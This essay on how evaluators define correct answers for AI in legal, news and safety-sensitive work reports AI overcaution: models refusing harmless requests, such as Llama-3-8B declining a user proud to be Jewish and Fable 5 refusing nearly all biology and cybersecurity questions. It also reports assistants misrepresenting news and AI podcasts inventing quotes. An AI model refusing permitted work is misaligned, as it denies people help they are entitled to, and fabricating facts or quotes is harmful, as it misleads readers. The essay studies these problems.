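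Disagreement is also common on narrower questions. For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people trained in French law decided whether passages from court decisions implicitly applied a given article of law. They disagreed on 339 of 1,015 items, and a third person settled those. The paper links the disputed items to Hart's penumbra.

The published totals show how much the final labels depended on the third person. The first two people had agreed on "yes" for 425 items, and the final labels include 450 "yes" answers, so the third person said "yes" to only 25 of the 339 disputed items. A third person more inclined to say "yes" could have raised the share of "yes" labels from 44% to as much as 75%. A model's score against these labels therefore depends partly on whether it shares one person's threshold.

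Some legal disagreements fade over time. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), legal experts marked the facts that mattered in past cases, and their agreement was surprisingly high on cases that had split the judges. The paper suggests that the law had settled by the time the experts read the cases.

### Language models as judges

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger had sued her friend, the driver, over a car accident. The judge had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped part of her damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap.

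Some versions of the case were in a Wyoming court, which follows the rule of applying the law of the place of the accident. Others were in South Dakota, where a looser standard tells judges to use the law of whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The expected answer there was the law of the state where both people lived. Overall, the judges gave the expected answer 52% of the time, and GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs.

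| Share giving the expected answer | Judges (average over four versions) | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming rule | About 77% | 100% | 0% |
| South Dakota standard | About 45% | 100% | 100% |

Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one answer. The materials listed several relevant connections, and one judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. If either answer counts as defensible in South Dakota, the judges' average over the eight versions rises from 61% to almost 90%. Much of the apparent gap between the judges and GPT-5 therefore depends on how the designers labelled the standard.

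The judges may also have been trying to avoid an unfair result. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, while the expected answers called for it in 46%. Formalists and realists would disagree about whether that is an error. *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning* (2026) argues that the main style of American judicial reasoning violates norms of principled reasoning, and questions whether machines should imitate it. Posner and Saran, by contrast, worry that a perfectly formalist machine could endanger the rule of law if human departures from the rules help people accept the law.

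GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, whichever law applied. A test with only South Dakota cases would have given it a perfect score.

In experiments that Posner and Saran summarise, Jonathan Choi found that models' answers were highly sensitive to the wording of a question and that models often disagreed with one another. When Posner and Saran reworded their own instructions, GPT-5 still gave the expected answer every time, but this test covered one case, with extensive legal materials attached.

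Some judges and scholars have asked models the narrower question of what a word in a legal text ordinarily means. For example, the US judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to explore the meaning of "landscaping". *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to such questions with people's and found at best a moderate correlation. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Better models might match ordinary speakers more closely, but *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that a single reply can still hide the rival readings that the parties are arguing about. If the company's lawyer asks what "material" means and gets one definition, she may not learn that the supplier's lawyer has a reasonable alternative.

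### Scoring complete pieces of work

Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, released a benchmark in May 2026 with more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria written by experts, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). That is about 60 criteria per task, and an agent must meet all of them to pass the task. Harvey's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best model passed 7.1% of tasks.

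Later versions have different tasks and scoring, so their results don't show how much models have improved. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, built with Harvey, also fails any work that contains a serious hallucination. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led with 20.8%, although it met 94.4% of the criteria. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but scored 8.9% because it averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led another version, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), with 27.08% in November.

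Requiring work to meet every criterion makes sense if nobody will check it before it reaches a client. But a lawyer who will revise a draft anyway may find it very useful even if it misses two points, provided she can tell which points it misses. Requiring every criterion also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly fails just 1% of criteria, and the errors are independent, perfect work graded on 60 criteria will fail 45% of the time.

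A list of criteria can also miss an error that matters more than everything on the list. In a Polish study, models wrote judgments for the exam that qualifies people for the public procurement appeals board. As Nagl recounts, an LLM judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), the examiners said such work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

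Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers judge drafts better by comparing them than by scoring them. They had a model write excellent, good and intermediate drafts for 30 tasks from Harvey, and 51 practising lawyers either scored the drafts against Harvey's criteria or chose the better draft in a pair. The draft intended to be better won 66.9% of the direct comparisons but only 54.2% of comparisons based on scores, where 50% is chance. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

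This doesn't prove that comparison captures quality better, because the better versions were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which version was longer, they estimated that about two thirds of the advantage over chance was linked to length, though length may partly reflect thoroughness. Harvey and Snorkel AI, which recruited most of the lawyers, supported the study and had employees among its authors.

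### Trials with law students

Randomised trials show whether people do better legal work with AI. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first of these. Law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders didn't know which students had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

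Newer tools did better. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, 127 students did six tasks: two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a tool that answers from legal sources. Both tools substantially improved quality in four of the six tasks, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). So people can benefit from tools that would probably fail most of the strict benchmarks.

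The benefit also depends on who uses the tool and for what. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial with about 100 students. Those who used AI to combine legal sources did that part 50% to 70% better, and they also did better on a later analysis they completed without AI. When everyone used AI to revise a memo, weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse.

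All three trials tested students, and disagreements between graders affect the grades. Asking users to judge the answers instead wouldn't solve this. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers, especially junior ones, often don't understand AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues well enough to evaluate them.

### Who has the last word

A company that tests a legal tool could use later court rulings to decide which answers were correct. Courts have the authority to decide, but few disputes reach a published ruling, and those that do may be unusual. The result also depends on the facts and the judge, so a good brief can lose. The law may also change. Kansas capped the passenger's damages when the judges took part in the experiment in 2017 and 2018, but the state's supreme court struck down the cap in 2019. Drozdov and colleagues therefore give an "answer as of" date where the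 law may change. And if Hart is right, a ruling on a doubtful case makes new law, so it doesn't show that contrary earlier advice was wrong.

A panel of experts can answer sooner, and averaging makes its grades more consistent. In the 1968 study, the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96. By the standard formula, the average of three professors' grades would have a reliability of about 0.81. But a consistent panel can still suppress a sound minority view. Nagl describes a Thai bar exam study in which three examiners disagreed on points the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the defensible minority reading.

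The client's aims matter most for advice and drafting. One of Harvey's tasks is to make a clause more favourable to the client, and judging the result requires knowing how much the client wants the deal. But a client's wishes can't change what a contract says, and a client may be happiest with wrong advice.

Professional duties limit what a lawyer may do for a client. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, for example, let the client set the objectives of the work but require the lawyer to tell the court about a controlling decision she knows goes against the client, if the other side hasn't cited it. Such duties rule out some drafts but don't rank the rest, and words like "competent" are themselves unclear in borderline cases.

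For the supplier contract, the company could assign each part of the assessment to the authority best placed to decide it. The contract and the cited decisions settle the citations and dates. A panel lists the defensible answers on "material" and grades the argument, keeping any minority view that its holder can support. The company's managers say whether they would prefer a refund or a new supplier, and the tester judges the advice against that aim. A reply that invents a court decision or proposes to mislead a court fails regardless of its other scores. If a court later rules on a similar contract, the panel should revise its list for future tests, but it needn't mark the old replies wrong.

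## Defining correct answers in editorial work

Editors also disagree about what makes a good answer, and courts will settle the question only in matters such as libel. AI tools now summarise articles, rewrite them, suggest headlines and answer questions about the news. An editor can check some of this work against a source but must use judgement for the rest.

### One news item, two summaries

Suppose a local newspaper reports on the leave assistant's mistake:

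> An AI assistant at a food company told eleven employees the wrong deadline for using leftover holiday, and four of them lost a total of nine days. The company blamed the software's supplier, which took 16 days to fix the fault. The supplier said the company had never removed its old handbook. "I trusted it and lost two days," said Maria Costa, who works in the warehouse. The company said on Monday that it would give the days back.

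Here are two possible summaries:

- **A:** Four workers lost nine days of holiday after a chatbot gave them the wrong deadline.
- **B:** A food company will restore leave that staff missed because of faulty advice from its AI assistant.

A and B are both accurate. A leads with the loss and leaves out the remedy, while B leads with the remedy and leaves out the size of the loss. Some editors would reject A because readers may think the workers are still worse off. Others would say B reads like the company's press release.

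| Part of a summary | Example of a problem | Can an editor check it against the article? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation | "I trusted it and lost two weeks" | Yes, word for word |
| Fact | Eleven workers lost holiday | Yes. Eleven got the wrong date, but four lost days |
| Attribution | "A supplier's mistake cost workers their holiday" | Yes. This is the company's claim, and the supplier disputes it |
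| Omission | Nothing about the company giving the days back | Partly. Editors may disagree about whether readers need it |
| Emphasis and tone | "Workers robbed of holiday by AI" | Mostly not |
| Fairness | The company's side appears without the supplier's | Partly. Editors may disagree about how much space each side needs |

Headlines and rewrites raise the same problems, and common metrics can conflict with editorial aims. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) examined summaries from three browsers. Of the articles that used clickbait or sensationalism, 86.6% had summaries with neither. But 78.0% of highly engaging articles had less engaging summaries. An editor who wants a neutral tone would probably see these changes as an improvement, but a manager who tracks clicks might not.

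### Counting shared words

The traditional way to score a summary is to count the words it shares with a reference summary that a person wrote. The best-known scores of this kind are called ROUGE. *ROUGE-1* counts single words, and *ROUGE-2* counts pairs of neighbouring words. *ROUGE-L* uses the longest series of words that appears in both summaries in the same order, even if there are other words in between. If the reference has r words or pairs, the new summary has c, and they share m, then

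F1 = 2m / (r + c)

With A as the reference, B's ROUGE-1 score is 4/32, or 0.13, because A has 15 words, B has 17, and they share only "a" and "of". Changing one word of A makes it false: "Four workers gained nine days of holiday after a chatbot gave them the wrong deadline."

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary B | 0.13 | 0 | 0.06 |
| The false summary | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

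A newspaper could add more references, but it couldn't cover every reasonable choice of words and emphasis.

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004, when most summarising systems copied sentences from the source. Its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings when researchers compared whole systems, but much less well for individual summaries. When Goyal, Li and Durrett compared news summaries in 2022, people preferred GPT-3's to those from older models, although GPT-3's ROUGE scores were lower.

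Later metrics were designed to compare meaning. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so it recognises many paraphrases. But as Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner* points out, it doesn't measure whether a summary is fair or whether its details appear in the article. Many teams now use LLM judges with written criteria. One early method, G-Eval, used GPT-4 to grade summaries from SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. According to Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation tools, its scores had a correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings. ROUGE's correlation on the same collection is only about 0.2. G-Eval was a clear improvement, but its scores still leave about three quarters of the variation in human ratings unexplained.

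### How newsrooms wrote their criteria

Reuters found that its own editors' summaries were unsuitable as references. *Iterative AI solution development and evaluation* (Schulz, 2025) describes how the news agency built a tool that drafts bullet-point summaries. The team chose four criteria, guided by the company's principles, which require independence and freedom from bias. Three editors then used the criteria to evaluate summaries of 28 stories.

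| | Existing human summaries | First AI version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 32% | 65% |
| Fully accurate | 82% | 91% |
| Good attribution | 90% | 85% |
| Unbiased | 93% | 94% |

The human summaries scored badly on completeness partly because they didn't repeat what was in the headline. When journalists later tried the AI tool, their main complaint was that its first bullet repeated the headline. The completeness criterion seems to have penalised people for leaving out something editors didn't want. The team changed the prompt, and the complaints appear to have stopped.

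The criteria also changed during development. By the third version, the team was scoring biased language separately from more fundamental bias. That version also wrote both long and short summaries. Accuracy was 97% for the long summaries and 100% for the short ones, and attribution was acceptable in 88% and 91% respectively. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the criteria had changed and the first test covered only 28 stories.

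Reuters journalists edit the bullets before publication, so the tool can be useful without being reliable. One tester rejected two of its three bullets, used the third as written, and said the tool had motivated them to write bullet points. A reader who saw the same three bullets unedited would have been much worse off.

Nguyen (2025) reports in *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* that editors at the newspaper met to turn reactions such as "this doesn't feel right" into a rubric for summaries. Some criteria are easy to check, such as whether a summary has more than two sentences, but others need judgement, such as whether it misrepresents the article's tone. Software scores every summary, and editors also review a random sample. The newspaper used the same approach to develop a tool that suggests image descriptions for blind readers, but Nguyen gives no scores.

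Some newsrooms start by deciding what they want to achieve. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, based on conversations with 20 newsroom leaders and experts, describes a Danish publisher that defines its role in society before it designs an AI tool. An Argentine fact-checking organisation wants to listen to its audience first. But efficiency is easier to measure. In a survey of 448 newsrooms that the article cites, time saved was the most common measure of success, reported by 42%.

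Scroll, an Indian news site, limits how much AI-assisted work its staff check because they were getting tired. Jessica Davis of USA Today argues that human review isn't scaling and that newsrooms need measured evaluations instead of a journalist's approval (GXpress' *USA Today's Davis* (2026)). Evaluations can also find problems that no reviewer would see in a single article. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gives the example of a translation tool that overuses male pronouns, which shows up only across thousands of texts.

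### The EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on the largest of these tests, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

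In the study, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions without knowing which assistant had written each one. They marked each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

| Criterion | Answers with significant issues | Range across broadcasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
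| Sourcing: the sources support the claims | 31% | 14–51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8–40% |
| Context: a non-expert gets enough information and relevant views | 14% | 4–24% |
| Opinion is distinct from fact | 6% | 1–17% |
| No added opinion that readers might attribute to the broadcaster | 6% | 2–15% |
| Any of these | 45% | 26–67% |

81% of answers had at least a minor issue. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers would have had significant issues. All four assistants had similar rates of accuracy issues, from 18% to 22%.

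Some errors were simple, such as answers from three assistants that identified Francis as the current Pope after his death, one of which also included the date he died. Others depended on context, such as an answer ChatGPT gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT, which stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of those events, and climate change had intensified 25 of the 29. The correct share was 86% of the events studied, but a reader would probably have understood it as 11%.

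Questions of fact weren't always easier to answer than questions of opinion. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues, because the reported toll kept changing, compared with 40% of answers about whether Orbán is a dictator. Answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup had significant issues 9% of the time.

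The differences between broadcasters are too large to be due to chance alone. Each broadcaster evaluated about 120 answers, so the margin of error on a result of 45% is roughly nine points either way. Assistants may have worked better in some languages, but journalists may also have applied the criteria differently, despite shared training and examples. The EBU warns against using the figures to compare countries. It doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer, which would have helped separate these explanations.

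Project teams checked every significant issue a journalist had recorded. These checks should have removed many false alarms, but they were less likely to find problems the journalists had missed.

The design has other limits:

- Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants also lifted their blocks for the test.
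- The broadcasters had an interest in the result. They compete with the assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work.
- Nobody rated answers from journalists or search engines in the same way. At Reuters, 18% of human summaries were less than fully accurate, so a comparison might have made the assistants look less bad.
- The assistants have changed since then. In the BBC's own tests, answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the new study, although the BBC had also moved from mostly paid or business versions to free ones.

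The EBU doesn't appear to have repeated the study in 2026, and in July it was still quoting the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Two other tests from that summer were more favourable to AI. The browser study found summaries broadly accurate, but a browser that summarises an open article doesn't have to find sources or work out which are current. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026). The chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, 2026). Unlike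 the EBU study, this test compared chatbots with search engines, but it covered only false claims from China, Iran and Russia.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

In December 2025, The Washington Post launched AI-generated podcasts after most of the test scripts had failed its own editorial review. Tani (2025), in *'Iterate through'*, reports that testers marked each script as publishable or not and were told to fail it when in doubt. Between 68% and 84% of scripts failed in three rounds of testing. The internal review concluded that further small prompt changes were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product team still recommended releasing the podcasts with a label warning of possible errors, and said it would keep working with the newsroom on the problems.

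After the podcast launched, staff described mispronounced words, invented or misattributed quotes, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the paper's. An editor called it "truly astonishing" that the launch had gone ahead. A spokesperson replied that the podcast was a beta and that the company fully launches such products only if they succeed with customers.

The failure rate is hard to interpret because a pass/fail mark treats a mispronounced name and an invented quote alike, and because a long script has more chances to fail. The Post would have learned much more about the risk by counting serious errors separately. But invented quotes are unacceptable however strict the test is, and the review gave little reason to expect small fixes to remove them.

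The newsroom and the product team also used different standards. The testers asked whether an editor would publish the script, while the company's defence depended on whether customers would like the podcast. Listeners can't tell from the audio that a quote is invented, so listening figures could rise while the errors continued. Tani's account mentions no pass rate required for release. If the two sides had agreed on a pass rate beforehand, the Post would have had to delay the launch or openly change its standard.

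A similar dispute arose at The New York Times in August 2026, when it began showing some visitors AI summaries in its search results that no editor had checked. The Times called this an experiment to improve search, but its union said it broke the newspaper's own rules on AI (Tani, 2026, *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries*).

### When experts and readers prefer different texts

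Readers' preferences can differ sharply from those of trained writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers to compare literary excerpts by people and by AI. These are the results for models that had only been prompted to imitate an author. An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI text.

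| | Trained writers | Other readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closer to the author's style (odds ratio) | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Better writing (odds ratio) | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Agreement on style (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Agreement on writing quality (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts. The other readers preferred the AI's writing overall, choosing it 50% to 62% of the time depending on the model, but they hardly agreed with one another. A newspaper that followed their majority vote would still disappoint many of them. When the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, however, the trained writers also preferred the AI text.

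*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies with conflicting results. Ordinary readers often preferred AI texts, in one case to Shakespeare and other famous writers, while literary experts favoured professional authors. The studies used different texts and models, which may explain some of the conflict. The paper also finds that readers fall into two main groups, one made up mostly of non-experts who value readable and varied language.

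News may differ from literature because people often read it for information. In a Swiss experiment, readers gave short news excerpts by journalists and by AI similar quality ratings when they didn't know who had written them (*Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, 2024). Yet in an earlier Swiss survey that the paper cites, only 29% of people said they would read news written entirely by AI. Their reluctance may therefore have more to do with trust or accountability than with the text's quality.

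Readers are also poorly placed to judge accuracy. Journalists in the EBU study said checking one answer could take several hours. Most readers don't try, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Like leaderboard votes, readers' ratings can show which summary they find clearer or more pleasant, but not which one has an altered quote.

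### Whose judgement should count?

One view is that the publication should decide, since its name is on the work and it has to answer for mistakes. A house style also makes verdicts more consistent. A financial paper might choose summary B and a trade union's magazine summary A, and an AI tool for either could follow that choice. But managers can change the standard when it becomes inconvenient, which is the complaint of the union at The New York Times.

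The EBU's approach relies instead on values that many news organisations share. Its *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists specific failures to meet these values, such as altering a quote or leaving out an important viewpoint. Shared criteria let outsiders test a company's product without accepting the company's definition of quality. But journalists can share blind spots. David Caswell, who worked at the BBC during the 2016 Brexit referendum, told the Reuters Institute that the BBC newsroom missed the public's anger because everyone lived in or near London. A panel from that newsroom might have agreed on which views a fair summary needed and still left out the views of half the country.

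Others would give readers the final say because the news is for them. Readers know best whether they understood a summary or found it too long. But they can't easily tell what it left out, and *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) notes that omissions are harder to detect when AI combines several sources into one text. Readers may also want conflicting things. A product manager at a rival of the Post told Tani that users often ask for personalised news, while a researcher at the Reuters Institute said people worry about missing important stories if their news is personalised.

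The people in a story have the most to lose from an error and may be the first to notice it. In the EBU study, ChatGPT said that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's conviction was quashed, but the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's evaluator called this "materially unfair" to the police and expected it to lead to a complaint. But the people in a story also want to look good. The food company would presumably choose B and Maria Costa would choose A, and neither should be able to veto an accurate summary.

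For the newspaper's summarising tool, it seems sensible to divide the decisions about what counts as correct. A summary fails if any quotation, fact or attribution doesn't match the article, whatever readers think of it. People in the story can challenge how the summary describes them, and an editor checks their complaints against the evidence. The publication chooses the emphasis and tone, and records its choice before testing the tool.

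Readers can help a newspaper judge omissions if it tests what they understood instead of asking which summary they prefer. It could show summary A to 100 people and ask whether the workers will get their holiday back. If 70 say no, A has misled most of its readers although every word is true, and the editors have a good reason to require the remedy in any summary. They would still have to decide whether to put the loss or the remedy first.

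## Defining correct answers in safety-sensitive work

Suppose a man asks the leave assistant for the home address of a colleague on sick leave because he wants to send her flowers. He is probably telling the truth, but a few people who make requests like this will be harassing the colleague they ask about, and the assistant can't tell who they are. Two HR specialists could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the assistant should share the address.

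### When to decline

A label such as "safe to answer" combines a forecast with a value judgement. The forecast is the probability p that answering will lead to harm. The value judgement is how bad that harm would be compared with turning away someone who meant well. Let C_h be the cost of the harm and C_r the cost of a needless refusal. On average, answering costs p × C_h. Refusing costs (1 − p) × C_r, because a refusal is needless only if no harm would have followed. The assistant should therefore decline when

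p × C_h > (1 − p) × C_r

or, rearranged,

p > C_r / (C_r + C_h)

With costs of 1 for a needless refusal and 9 for harm, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%.

Suppose both specialists put the probability of harm at 5%. One uses the 10% threshold and would give the address. The other thinks the harm is 49 times as bad as a needless refusal, so her threshold is 2% and she would decline. Better data on harassment wouldn't settle this, because they already agree on the risk. Matching labels can also hide disagreement. A third specialist who put the probability at 20% and used the 10% threshold would decline too, although she disagrees with the second about both the risk and the costs. HR would learn more by asking each specialist for a probability and a cost ratio, though people may find the ratio hard to state.

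The rule assumes that refusing prevents the harm. If two thirds of harassers would find the address elsewhere, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. The probability also depends on what people do with a reply, which is hard to judge from the text alone, as the medical trial showed.

### Partial answers

The assistant could also offer to forward the flowers. Suppose this gives well-meaning people 80% of what they wanted and cuts the risk of harm to a twentieth. With costs of 1 and 9, the average cost of each reply is:

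| Reply | If the probability of harm is 5% | If it is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the address | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| Refuses | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Offers to forward the flowers | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Forwarding is the best choice whenever the probability is between about 2% and 64%. A test set that labels each request "answer" or "refuse" has no label for forwarding. Its graders would have to count an offer to forward as one or the other, and they might give a bare refusal the same mark.

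OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how this approach failed on a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

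*Safe-completion* training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead of the request. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse with a reason and some alternatives. In training, each reply earns a reward of

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation earns nothing, however helpful it is. But a fully helpful reply with a minor violation (s = 0.8) earns more than a perfectly safe reply with a helpfulness of 0.7. Whoever defines the safety scale therefore still decides how much risk a given amount of help is worth.

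The researchers compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this training. People judged the models' replies to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The automated scores are harder to interpret. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness score rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but a bare refusal scored 1 and a reply with concrete alternatives scored 3, so some of the gain comes from how the scale defines helpfulness.

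The method also made failures less serious. On prompts related to biological risks, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole gap. A later method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), adds explanations and alternatives to refusals without changing the decision to refuse.

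### Who rates a conversation as unsafe

Ratings of harmful language depend partly on the rater's beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that more conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, studied chatbot conversations in which people had tried to provoke an unsafe reply. For the more detailed of their two datasets, they recruited 123 people in the US, with a mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups, who all rated the same 350 conversations. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations in a conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall rating of it unsafe.

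After removing 19 raters for poor work, the researchers had 104 ratings of every conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Careless errors would probably have been more balanced, so the experts seem to have used a stricter standard or noticed problems that most raters missed.

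The dataset can't separate those two explanations, because nobody asked the raters how likely they thought harm was or how much risk they would accept. The scoring rule also makes individual raters look stricter than they may be. Someone who independently has a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe. Some of the 19 raters were removed partly for giving every conversation the same label, which a careless rater might do, but so would a rater with an extreme threshold.

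Differences between ethnic groups were real but hard to summarise, because Latine raters had the highest agreement with one another by a standard measure of reliability, while White raters had the highest by two other measures. Each group had between 13 and 25 people, too few for a company to predict what a whole community considers safe. Even if a team keeps the full distribution of labels, the assistant still has to give one reply.

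### Tests of needless refusal

A model that refuses everything would score well on a test made up only of harmful requests, so researchers also test harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, and OR-Bench has a larger collection of borderline but harmless prompts.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 open-weight models, mostly older ones, on tests of both kinds. They measured the share of harmless prompts that a model refused and the share of harmful prompts to which it gave an unsafe reply. The last two columns of this table apply the costs of 1 and 9 to their OR-Bench results, assuming that either 10% or 1% of requests are harmful:

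| Model | Needless refusals | Unsafe replies | Cost per 100 requests, 10% harmful | Cost per 100 requests, 1% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 10.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 27.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 47.2 | 41.3 |

Llama is better than DeepSeek if one request in ten is harmful but worse if one in a hundred is, so a team can't choose between them without knowing how often its own users make harmful requests. Qwen is better than both in either case because it is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the rates of needless refusals and unsafe replies were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so frequent needless refusals are no evidence that a model is safe. Making a particular model more cautious will still usually reduce unsafe replies and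 increase needless refusals.

Some refusals are absurd, such as when Llama-3-8B declined to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, saying that a reply might seem discriminatory. Al Hasan and Biswas's two LLM judges agreed closely about needless refusals but much less about unsafe replies. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that these benchmarks also test each prompt separately, so they don't show whether a small change of wording would change the result.

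Newer models can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model and still responded safely to most harmful requests. But a model with a low refusal rate can still have other problems. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 made very few needless refusals on prompts covered by its usage policy, but gave some worse replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the instructions in its own app largely fixed these.

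Fable 5 also shows how much a refusal rate depends on the questions. Separate classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure. A user who got a good answer from Opus 4.8 would prefer the first set, but a buyer who wants to know what Fable 5 itself will do needs the second.

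For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and accepted that this would block some harmless uses. In the formula, a more capable model raises C_h, which lowers the threshold for refusing. We can't tell from the formula whether Anthropic chose the right margin, because that depends on how Anthropic valued the blocked work.

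### Written behaviour policies

Some developers publish long documents that say how their models should behave. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a public reference that people can use to understand and criticise its approach. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, so a user can change a default style but can't override a basic safety rule. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating good judgement. Clear rules are easier to test, but judgement may work better in cases the writers didn't foresee.

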